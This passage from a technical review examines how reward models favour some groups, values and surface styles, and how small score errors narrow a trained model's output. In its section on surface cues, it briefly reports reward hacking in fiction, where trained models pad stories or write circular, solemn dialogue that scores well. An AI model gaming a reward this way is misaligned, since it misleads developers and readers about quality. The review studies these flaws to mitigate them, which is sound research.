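### Favouring one group or satisfying neither

Scores can fail a group by following another group's preferences, or by averaging the two groups' preferences and favouring an answer that neither likes best. Suppose a user asks whether to move home to look after an ageing father. Answer A stresses family duty, answer B stresses the user's own life, and answer C lists considerations without giving advice. The table shows how two groups choose between these answers, and what a reward model's training data would contain with two mixtures of raters.

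| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Equal mixture | Nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 54.5% |
| B over C | 5% | 60% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| A over B | 97% | 3% | 50% | 87.6% |

If nine in ten raters come from Group 1, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores A about 0.12 above C and far above B, so Group 1 gets its favourite answer and Group 2 gets the one it likes least. With equal numbers of raters from each group, C scores 0.73 above both A and B. Best-of-n sampling would then show everyone C, the answer without advice, although neither group likes it best.

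Recruiting more raters from Group 2 therefore removes the favouritism but makes the compromise answer, C, score highest. Equal accuracy for both groups doesn't rule this out, because in the equal mixture the scores match 67.5% of each group's votes on the pairs that include C. A tester also has to check whether the top-scoring answer is any group's first choice. Some developers may want C because everyone finds it tolerable, but they should know that they are choosing it.

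### Which opinions score highest by default

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents. She had the models score every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, then used a softmax to convert each question's scores into percentages. She measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models date from about 2023, and she ran them in 2024.

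The match varied more between models than between groups. On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models' rankings of the survey groups, from best to worst match, were largely similar. The average Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.67, ranging from 0.30 among ethnic groups to 0.91 among income groups. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and the worst included some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

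These rankings are weaker evidence of shared opinions than they seem, because the measure also depends on how spread out the percentages are. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four ordered answers. A scorer that gives all four the same score gets a match of 0.83, while one that puts all its probability on the most popular answer gets 0.67. For a group that splits 70, 20, 7 and 3%, the first scorer's match falls to 0.64. Scorers that rate all answers equally would therefore all rank divided groups above united ones, even though their scores favour no group's opinions. This could explain part of the poor match with people at the political extremes, who may agree with each other more.

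Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, avoided this problem by making scorers choose between two complete replies. They took value questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects like religion, authority and trust. Ten of the questions place respondents on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. For each question they found a related prompt in PRISM, and GPT-4o wrote replies that took contrasting stances. They also had the replies rewritten to be verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

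Two Skywork reward models and four LLM judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored replies without any information about the user. All six favoured secular replies and, moderately, those reflecting self-expression values. They largely agreed in giving higher scores to replies that placed little importance on God, national pride and respect for authority, but differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. The researchers classified 29% of about 94,000 survey respondents as holding secular and self-expression values, and 41% as holding the opposite combination. Most scorers also favoured verbose, cold and difficult replies, though Gemini favoured concise ones.

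The direction of the value leaning is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Each survey question has only one matching prompt, so the result on the importance of God depends on replies to a single prompt. GPT-4o may have written the secular replies better than the religious ones, so a scorer could prefer them for their quality. Human reviewers judged 98.6% of the sampled material valid, but the published criteria don't establish that both stances were equally well argued. The style contrasts were also extreme. Verbose replies averaged 218 words and concise ones 49, and the difficult replies had a reading level of about grade 22, far beyond secondary school.

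### Leanings inherited from the base model

Raters are an obvious source of such leanings, but in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the language model underlying a reward model is another. They tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each model score words as answers to 54 variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and of the same question about the worst thing. The words came from a psychological dictionary of agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship), and the researchers compared how the two kinds ranked.

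When scoring words as the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Among their ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. One developer trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest while the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest.

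The same difference appears before any reward model training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to these words, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. They then compared "Freedom" with "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, using a measure based on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. In every pairing, Llama leaned further towards "Freedom", and the difference generally grew with model size.

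The researchers trained their own reward models on the two small base models, with identical data and settings, to test whether preference data remove the difference. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork's dataset, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and around 100,000 pairs seemed to be needed to offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, leaned even more towards communion than Gemma, and that much data did not close its gap to the other two. Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings.

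Preference data can therefore shrink an inherited leaning, but a developer can't assume that the data have removed it. The leaning probably persists because few preference pairs contain a choice between anything like freedom and love, so training on them does little to change the network's initial order. Rebalancing the raters wouldn't help if the pairs don't cover the question on which the groups differ. High accuracy on RewardBench doesn't rule out such a leaning either, since all ten models were chosen from its leaderboard. In reinforcement learning, a leaning can enter twice, through the score and through the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

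The evidence is limited mainly to single-word answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several words. The training experiments used base models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and far less data than was used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. However, the labels in that larger dataset are mostly machine-made and may have their own biases.

A reward model can also still disagree with labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained without Anthropic's 160,800 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness and one trained with them. The first agreed with the human labels on 57% of those pairs and the second on 74%. The 26% that the second version got wrong, judged by the human labels, consisted of 18% that the first had also got wrong and 8% that the first had got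 right. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both versions got wrong, compared with 86% of those that both got right. Many of the pairs that both got wrong may therefore have doubtful labels, so the 26% doesn't measure inherited values.

### Telling a reward model whose preference counts

The easiest way to get a reward model to follow a preference is to state it in the request. *RMGAP* tests this with 1,097 instances from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each instance, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A further model call then wrote four versions of the request, each meant to make a different answer the best. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each version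 also has two paraphrases, which test whether the ranking stays the same when the wording changes.

A scorer that ignores the stated preference ranks the four answers in the same order every time. Each answer is correct in a quarter of cases, so this scorer ranks exactly 50% of pairs correctly and picks the best of four answers 25% of the time. It also gets a perfect consistency score, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy. The table compares this baseline with three of the 24 scorers tested, across all four domains.

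| Scorer | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any scorer that ignores the preference | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scored by token probability | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |

On writing alone, the Skywork model chose the right answer in 67.7% of pairs and 45.2% of best-of-four comparisons. A scorer that followed the stated preference in 35% of pairs and a fixed preference in the rest would get about the same share of pairs right. Qwen2.5-7B, rating writing answers one at a time, identified the best of four only 11.2% of the time, probably because it gave several answers the same rating and ties count as errors.

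Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and no users voted on them. People inspected a random 20% of the instances. The scores therefore measure how well a model matches answers to explicit style requests in English. A user who asked for a formal answer might still have preferred a different one. Even so, a model that misses explicit requests this often is unlikely to do well when it has to infer the preference.

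EValueSteer requires such inference. Its 288 user profiles combine 18 sets of survey answers with 16 combinations of style preferences. Each set contains around 200 statements based on one real respondent's answers. Most of the statements are irrelevant to a given request, so the scorer has to find the ones that matter and choose between two replies. The 165,888 pairs combine these profiles with 24 conversations, four style contrasts and six ways of pairing the replies. They cover many users but few topics, so a new sample of topics could change the results more than one would expect from the number of pairs.

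The best scorer's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with the full profile and an instruction about whether values or style took priority. A scorer that ignores the user should get about 50% if each reply is correct for half the users, so the 42% may mean the profiles are not perfectly balanced against the scorer's default leanings. Given the profiles, the scorers were only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones, so a strong default leaning evidently doesn't prevent a scorer from using information about someone with other values.

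Ghate and colleagues contrast the 75% with an accuracy of over 99% when a model sees only the relevant preferences. But they kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly under that condition, which largely explains the higher figure and makes the comparison less informative. Measuring how much irrelevant statements lower accuracy would require testing each scorer with both the full and the shortened profile.

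When the value and style preferences favoured different replies and the prompt didn't rank them, the scorers followed style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The gap was largest for the Qwen-based Skywork model, at 47 points. A significant bias remained with four statements of each kind, so the long list of values doesn't fully explain the gap. But a 49-word reply is easy to tell from a 218-word one, while some of the replies meant to contradict a user's values were only neutral. The experiment shows that scorers follow an obvious style cue over a subtler value cue, and the gap might be smaller if both contrasts were equally obvious.

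Reasoning before the verdict helped some LLM judges use values. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 5 to 6 points and Qwen2.5-7B gained 2 to 4, but Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve. The researchers suspect that a limit on Gemini's output kept it from improving.

A bare demographic label worked worse than either an explicit request or a detailed profile. Elle told the models in three ways to answer as a member of a group, for example as someone born female. The effects were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale up to 1, and most models matched the group's real answers better without the instruction. These older scalar models had not been trained to use such instructions, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

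### Whether the categories stereotype people

All these tests use categories, which can stereotype people. A woman in the American South may not hold the average views of Southern women, and a religious person may prefer a secular answer to some questions. The two scales used in EValueSteer explain 70 to 75% of the variance in values between countries, but this doesn't show how well they describe individuals within a country. Splitting each scale at its midpoint also puts some people with nearly identical answers into opposite groups.

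The objection applies most strongly to the demographic labels. If 60% of a group and 50% of everyone prefer an answer, the label should move the score gap by only about 0.41. A model that always switched to the group's favourite answer would be wrong about 40% of its members. A small response to a demographic label can therefore be correct, and the fault in Elle's results is that the match with the group usually got worse. The objection applies less to the value profiles, because the correct reply depends on the respondent's own answers, and a scorer doesn't have to guess a person's religion from their nationality. However, the style preferences are invented, and the benchmark assigns every combination of them to every value profile, whether or not real people combine them.

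Testing without groups would hide the biases the tests are meant to find, because scores can be well calibrated over all raters and still have large errors for each group. Testers can check how much groups matter by comparing the variance between group shares with the variance of all votes, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of all raters who prefer the answer. If two equally large groups prefer an answer at rates of 60% and 40%, group membership explains 0.01 of a total variance of 0.25, or 4%. At rates of 90% and 10%, it explains 64%. In the first case, steering by group would miss nearly all the variation between people, though a consistent bias against one group could still matter.

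Groups also don't have to be demographic. Parappan and Henao describe forming them from the reasons raters give for their labels, from an established list of human values, or from attributes such as age and ethnicity. They treat the demographic groups as stand-ins for cultural perspectives, not as values in themselves. Grouping by reasons lets the same person belong to different groups on different questions, so it doesn't assume that one group membership determines all of a person's opinions. But some datasets contain no reasons, and if a language model supplies them afterwards, the groups depend partly on assumptions built into that model about why people chose as they did.

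## Why generic quality scores miss what people value

A description of the reader helps only if the scorer gives weight to what that reader values. Readers of a story or slogan may want originality, humour or a distinctive voice, and general-purpose reward models often seem to give these qualities too little weight. This may be because raters answered the wrong question, raters compared the wrong pairs, the model learned surface cues, or a single score fixes trade-offs that should vary. More than one of these explanations may be true.

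Two good answers to "Write a metaphor about time" show how each cause would work. Answer A is polished and conventional: "Time is a river, carrying each of us gently to the sea." Answer B is odd and vivid: "Time is a pickpocket who shakes your hand, asks after your mother and leaves with your knees." Say that A has one unit more polish and B has one unit more surprise. If the scorer simply adds up qualities, the score gap is

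$$r(B)-r(A) = w_{\text{surprise}} - w_{\text{polish}} - c$$

where the weights $w$ set how much each quality counts and $c$ is any bonus that A gets for a surface cue. Suppose 60% of readers prefer B. Weights of 1.0 for surprise and 0.6 for polish, with no bonus, give the right gap of 0.4. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time, and each change is enough to put A ahead. The numbers are invented.

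| Cause | What changes | Gap | Predicted share for B | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.4 | 60% | |
| Question put to raters | Asked for the more helpful answer, raters give surprise a weight of 0.3 | −0.3 | 43% | Plausible, from comparisons between datasets |
| Training pairs | No pair varies in surprise, so its weight stays at a starting value of 0 | −0.6 | 35% | Experiments with conflicting results |
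| Surface cues | A gets a bonus of 0.5 for familiar phrasing | −0.1 | 48% | Experiments, mostly outside creative writing |
| Single number | Practical requests dominate the data and pull the weight of surprise down to 0.1 | −0.5 | 38% | Certain where readers disagree, plausible across prompts |

### The question put to raters

A preference label records only what the rater was judging. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes the contents of RLHFlow, a mix of about 796,000 training samples from public datasets.

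| Part of the mix | What the labels record | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's judgements, mainly of instruction-following and truthfulness | 43% |
| UltraInteract | Preferences between solutions to reasoning tasks | 20% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | People's choices between chatbot replies | 14% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Which of two Reddit replies scored higher | 12% |
| HelpSteer | People's ratings of helpfulness, coherence and similar criteria | 5% |
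| PKU-SafeRLHF | Experts' comparisons of safety and helpfulness | 3% |
| Two Distilabel sets | GPT-4's preferences between dialogue replies | 3% |

None of these descriptions mentions originality, voice or humour, and at least 45% of the labels come from GPT-4. In HH-RLHF as a whole, annotators chose the reply they judged more helpful and less harmful, according to *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The criteria for WritingPreferenceBench, on which scalar reward models did so badly, are quite different. *Beyond Correctness* lists them as creativity, stylistic sophistication and emotional resonance.

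Other studies leave the criteria open. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the response they preferred, or a tie, and to justify the choice. They also told participants to pay close attention to content and formatting, which may have led them to give formatting more weight. An open question lets people reward originality, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people interpret identical questions differently. The labels in Fein and colleagues' LitBench data come from the upvotes of Reddit readers, who were not given a set question.

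Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the setting matters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they studied seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each answer into a numerical representation and trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. A language model then described each difference in words, and a regression estimated its effect on the votes, controlling for answer length. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. In PRISM, the strongest effect was a dislike of an informal tone. A model trained on a mixture of these datasets may learn little about humour, because the labels partly cancel out.

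These datasets also differ in their voters, prompts and answers, so the question put to raters may not explain the difference. Prompts could matter because, for example, a joke is usually a poor reply to someone who needs legal advice. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers could show all raters the same pairs of poems, randomly assigning half to choose the better poem overall and half to choose the more original or more enjoyable one. They would then train a reward model on each set of labels. If the two models scored new poems alike, the wording of the question would not be an important cause.

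Some evidence suggests that asking more specific questions does not easily solve this problem. Gehrmann cites two studies in which more detailed instructions did little to change how well LLM judges performed. *JudgmentBench* (2026) produced legal texts of deliberately different quality and had annotators evaluate them. Annotators recovered the intended quality levels better, and in less time, when they compared texts directly than when they scored them against rubrics written by experts. However, lawyers may largely agree on what makes legal writing good, so a general question may capture quality in law better than it captures originality in a poem.

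### Pairs with an obvious loser

Many training pairs contain one clearly worse answer. From such pairs, a network can learn to recognise errors, evasions and irrelevance without learning how to choose between two good metaphors. The Bradley-Terry loss limits how much these pairs contribute once the network has learned to separate them. When the preferred answer scores 4 points higher, the model gives it a 98% probability of being preferred, and the gradient on the scores is less than a twentieth of what it would be if the scores were equal. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the same property to argue that pairs with small gaps teach a model more.

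However, close pairs help with surprise only if their answers differ in surprise. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences. They compare PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants received the same instruction for starting conversations. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's pairs differ more in content because a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values. Datasets can also differ in how much formatting varies within pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures a trait's relevance, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the answers differ on that trait. It reports a relevance of 0.60 for the use of bold and italics in Arena data but 0.02 in PRISM.

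Cleaning the data can remove the pairs that matter most for taste. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that developers often discard pairs whose answers have similar ratings. In UltraFeedback, language models supplied the ratings, and about half the pairs differ by less than one point. If a language model rated the river and pickpocket metaphors for time equally, such a filter would drop the pair, even if readers strongly preferred one. Screening prompts carries a similar risk. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses a language model to rate prompts on seven criteria, including clarity, specificity and completeness, then rewrites them to correct the faults it found. Making a prompt such as "Write a metaphor about time" more specific would leave less room for different good answers.

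However, experiments on ordinary chat data don't show that keeping close pairs helps. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty and used DPO to train a language model on 5,000 pairs from each. The pairs with the largest rating gaps gave the best results and those with the smallest gaps the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that pairs with small reward margins trained models poorly. Pang and colleagues got better results from close pairs by training the model to imitate the preferred answer without comparing it to the rejected one. This shows that the preferred answers were useful, but not whether the labels reflected a real difference between the two answers. Their main benchmarks also used LLM judges, which may miss the same qualities as the training labels.

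A small rating gap can mean two mediocre answers or two excellent ones, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why the excellent ones matter more. In the ideal solution for reinforcement learning, an answer's probability grows with the exponential of its score over $\beta$. Assume that the starting model's answers have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring tenth then receives this share of the trained model's probability:

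$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}-e^{0.9/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta}-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ this is 63%, while the lower-scoring half of the answers receives less than 1%. Mistakes in ranking the best answers therefore matter far more than mistakes in ranking the worst.

The researchers tested the idea with rubrics instead of Bradley-Terry scores. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between two answers. The researchers used the resulting scores to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one set of general prompts, its win rate against a stronger version of the model was 33.5% when the refinement used two good answers, 36.8% with two great ones and 39.7% with four varied pairs of great ones. The gain from good to great answers is small for 1,000 test prompts, but great answers also gave better results on the other three prompt sets. The researchers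 deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the criteria and to judge the results, which kept the standard constant. The experiment supports using great, varied answers to refine the criteria, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting model's creative writing.

Scalar reward models failed on WritingPreferenceBench even though most of its pairs did not require a fine distinction between two excellent texts. This is evidence that a shortage of close training pairs is not the whole explanation. The models' training pairs may not have varied in originality at all, and adding more close pairs of the usual kind would not fix that.

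### Length, formatting and familiar styles

The experimental evidence is strongest for surface cues, because researchers can change one feature of an answer while keeping the rest roughly the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration, so both texts in each pair had been rewritten. Three people, four Skywork reward models and three LLM judges evaluated each pair.

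Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Conflicts were most common for jargon and vagueness, at above 50%, and least common for lists, at about 13%. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The conflict rates overstate the models' errors where people are divided, because the majority vote of three people is then nearly random. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so some of the conflict over flattery may be noise. But noise in the human labels would not explain why the models favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

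The training data partly explains these biases. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, annotators had chosen the answer with list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The reward models preferred jargon much more strongly than the annotators did. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, average conflict fell to 32.5%, so the extra pairs removed only part of the problem. Results improved most for vagueness and jargon but became slightly worse for lists and flattery.

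Newer reward models can have the opposite bias to older ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older DeBERTa reward model and four recent ones, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with either correct answers of about 170 words or padded correct answers of about 480. Padding made the older model more likely to choose the correct answer and several of the newer ones less likely to. The newer models' developers had tried to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Either bias may distort the scores of stories, where length can serve a purpose that padding in a mathematical solution does not.

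The same study found a less obvious cue, resemblance to the writing of a particular language model. For each of ten models $m$, the researchers computed $s_m(y \mid x)$, the log-probability per byte that the model gives to answer $y$, and compared it with the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

A high value means that the text is more typical of that model than of the others. The researchers correlated these values with reward scores for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Squaring these figures gives the share of variance in reward ranks associated with style, about 1% on average and 4 to 16% for individual models.

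The one per cent figure covers good and bad answers to many prompts, so style could account for a larger share of the variance among good answers to a single prompt. Suppose style contributes a variance of 1 to the scores and everything else contributes 99. If the variance from everything else falls to 9 among good answers to one prompt, while style's stays at 1, style accounts for 10% of the total. It could then determine whether the river or the pickpocket scores higher. The direction of the effect would depend on the reward model, because some correlations are positive and others negative. The correlations also don't prove that style itself changes the score. Answers that resemble a capable model's writing may be better, and pooling raw scores from many prompts adds variation unrelated to quality. Rewriting the same metaphor in the styles of several models would test the effect of style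 more directly.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal states for padded and concise answers, then removed the direction between the two averages from its later calculations. Among 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. They consider sensitivity to model styles too entangled with other signals for such a simple correction.

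Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to reduce the influence of five cues at once: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They identified the neurons whose activity correlated most with each cue and fixed their activity at its median value. This changed less than 2% of the neurons. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 86.7% to 86.8% for one reward model and from 89.0% to 89.1% for the other. Both models became slightly less accurate when the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Language models trained on the corrected scores did somewhat better on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an LLM judge. The small changes may mean that these cues explain few of the remaining errors, or that the method leaves much of their influence in place.

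Most of this evidence comes from factual questions and general chat. For fiction, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that required penalties in addition to the reward model's scores. One is dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles. Another is stories that run well over 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues, and score higher than more focused stories for the same prompt. A reward model that treats solemn phrasing or length as a sign of literary quality could rank a story with these faults above a short, funny one.

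### One trade-off for every prompt and reader

A single quality score implies a trade-off between surprise and polish. That trade-off can vary by prompt, because a reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response. It could reward surprise in a poem and penalise it in a tax letter. But the model has to learn this difference from examples, and if most of them are practical requests, it may apply the trade-off that suits those requests to poems as well.

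In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the requests. A reward model might extend the penalty to prompts where sustainability matters, though the researchers did not test this. Adding the prompt to the numerical representations of the answers did not improve predictions of the votes, which is some evidence against this concern, but the reason may be that answers usually reveal what the user asked for.

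Differences between readers are a stricter limit, because a reward model with no information about the reader gives the same score gap between A and B for everyone. In Community Alignment, the choice between paragraphs and bulleted lists divided annotators far more than any other feature. Lists were much more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Fixed trade-offs therefore clearly fail some readers, but learning a personal weight for this feature from up to 16 of an annotator's conversations improved a standard measure of prediction by at most 1.1%.

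Several methods make the trade-off between qualities explicit. The reward model in *UniCreative* (2026), built for creative writing, writes criteria for each prompt before comparing two texts. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model to infer which features led to each human choice. It sorts 25 features into five groups and selects one from each. Vividness is in the style group with clarity, conciseness, format and consistency, so a label cannot record both vividness and conciseness as reasons for a choice.

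Criteria help only if they capture what separates the answers. According to *Beyond Rubrics*, prompt-specific rubrics can fail because the language models that write them see only the prompt. The resulting criteria can require superficial features and miss the differences that matter. A rubric for the time prompt might require a clear comparison and a consistent image, which both metaphors provide. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, rubrics written from the prompt alone led to a win rate of 31.3% on the general prompts, compared with 39.7% after GPT-4.1 had studied varied excellent answers. Both kinds of rubric produce one weighted average, so the improvement came from better criteria, not from abandoning the single score.

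### What generic scores still do well

A defender of generic scores can reply that their main purpose is to reject bad answers, and that they do this well. If a third answer to the time prompt explained how to set an alarm clock, almost any modern reward model should score it below both metaphors. The three reward models that Shinoda and colleagues evaluated scored between 86.7% and 96.6% on RewardBench. Gehrmann reports a similar pattern in translation, where models were nearly perfect when human ratings of the two translations were far apart but often did poorly when the ratings were close.

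A developer can reasonably use a generic score to remove obvious failures before people or a specialised model choose among the rest. The score is less reliable when a bad answer looks good. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the 70-billion-parameter model that scored 96.6% on RewardBench chose the better answer only 52.4% of the time. Even obvious faults may get through in fiction, since *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* includes a creative-writing penalty for stray foreign characters and broken phrases in the middle of sentences.

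## How small score errors narrow what a trained model writes

A reward model that slightly misjudges two good answers does little harm if a developer uses it only to reject bad ones. The same mistake can matter much more when the scores are used to train a language model. If river metaphors score a little higher than equally good pickpocket metaphors, the trained model may almost stop using the pickpocket ones. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

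### How training enlarges a small gap

For two answers to the same prompt, the ideal solution for reinforcement learning gives the odds

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose people rate the two metaphors equally, but the reward model scores the river 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap predicts that 62% of people prefer the river, which is only 12 percentage points too high. But with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the river's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. A model that initially wrote both metaphors equally often would then write the river 99.3% of the time.

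The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\beta$. The last column shows the result if 60% of people actually prefer one metaphor and the reward model correctly scores it 0.41 higher.

| $\beta$ | River's share when nobody prefers it but it scores 0.5 higher | Favourite's share when 60% prefer it and the score is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 88% |
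| 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even a perfectly calibrated score therefore narrows the output when $\beta$ is small. Errors in the score cause a different problem, which is that the model learns to favour some responses over others when people have no preference between them.

Only the ratio of the score gap to $\beta$ matters, so multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten has the same effect on training as dividing $\beta$ by ten. A benchmark that measures only accuracy gives the same result before and after the scores are multiplied.

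Errors also don't cancel out over many prompts. Suppose that before training, a model writes ten equally good metaphors equally often, and errors spread their scores evenly from 0 to 0.5. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, the top-scoring metaphor makes up 43% of the answers, the top three together make up 81%, and the last makes up 0.3%. If the errors are random, the model learns to favour an arbitrary answer to each prompt. A thousand bakeries that each ask for a slogan may then get much the same one, though none of them would notice from its own answer.

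These percentages describe the end point of ideal training. Developers usually stop earlier, so real models may narrow less.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling can narrow the output without any training. If the river always scores higher than the pickpocket, the user sees the pickpocket only when all n samples are about the pickpocket. If the model is equally likely to write about either, the river's share is $1 - 0.5^n$, which is 75% for two samples, 94% for four and 99.6% for eight. With eight samples, the odds of the river are 255 to 1, higher than in the reinforcement learning example.

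Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.01 or 0.5. Shrinking the errors therefore helps in reinforcement learning but not in this simple case of best-of-n, where the pickpocket answer has a fair chance only if the scores tie and the developer breaks ties at random. Best-of-n can also make a rare answer common. If the river answer makes up 5% of samples and always scores highest, best-of-n selects it in 81% of batches of 32.

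In practice, the score also depends on how the model words each metaphor. If wording gives each metaphor's scores a standard deviation of 1 and the river's average is still 0.5 higher, the river is chosen in only about 71% of batches of 16. The formula for reinforcement learning still multiplies the river's odds by 148, provided that wording affects both metaphors' scores in the same way.

### Typicality bias

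A general preference for familiar text would always push a model towards what it already tends to write, whereas random errors would favour common answers on some prompts and unusual ones on others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have such a preference, which they call typicality bias, and that it plays a central role in mode collapse. They cite psychological research that found people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

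The researchers estimated the bias from HelpSteer, whose raters judged answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured an answer's typicality by the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that a base model, a language model before any fine-tuning, gives it. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating. The weight on typicality, $\alpha$, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

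Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. The more typical one may also have been clearer or more complete, so part of $\alpha$ may be a deserved advantage. The estimate also doesn't come from poems or stories specifically.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check with five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The paper describes this as 4 to 12 points above chance, but two of the summary results are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above. These pairs were not matched on correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

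To see how the bias could affect training, write the score as an answer's true value plus $\alpha$ times the log of its starting probability:

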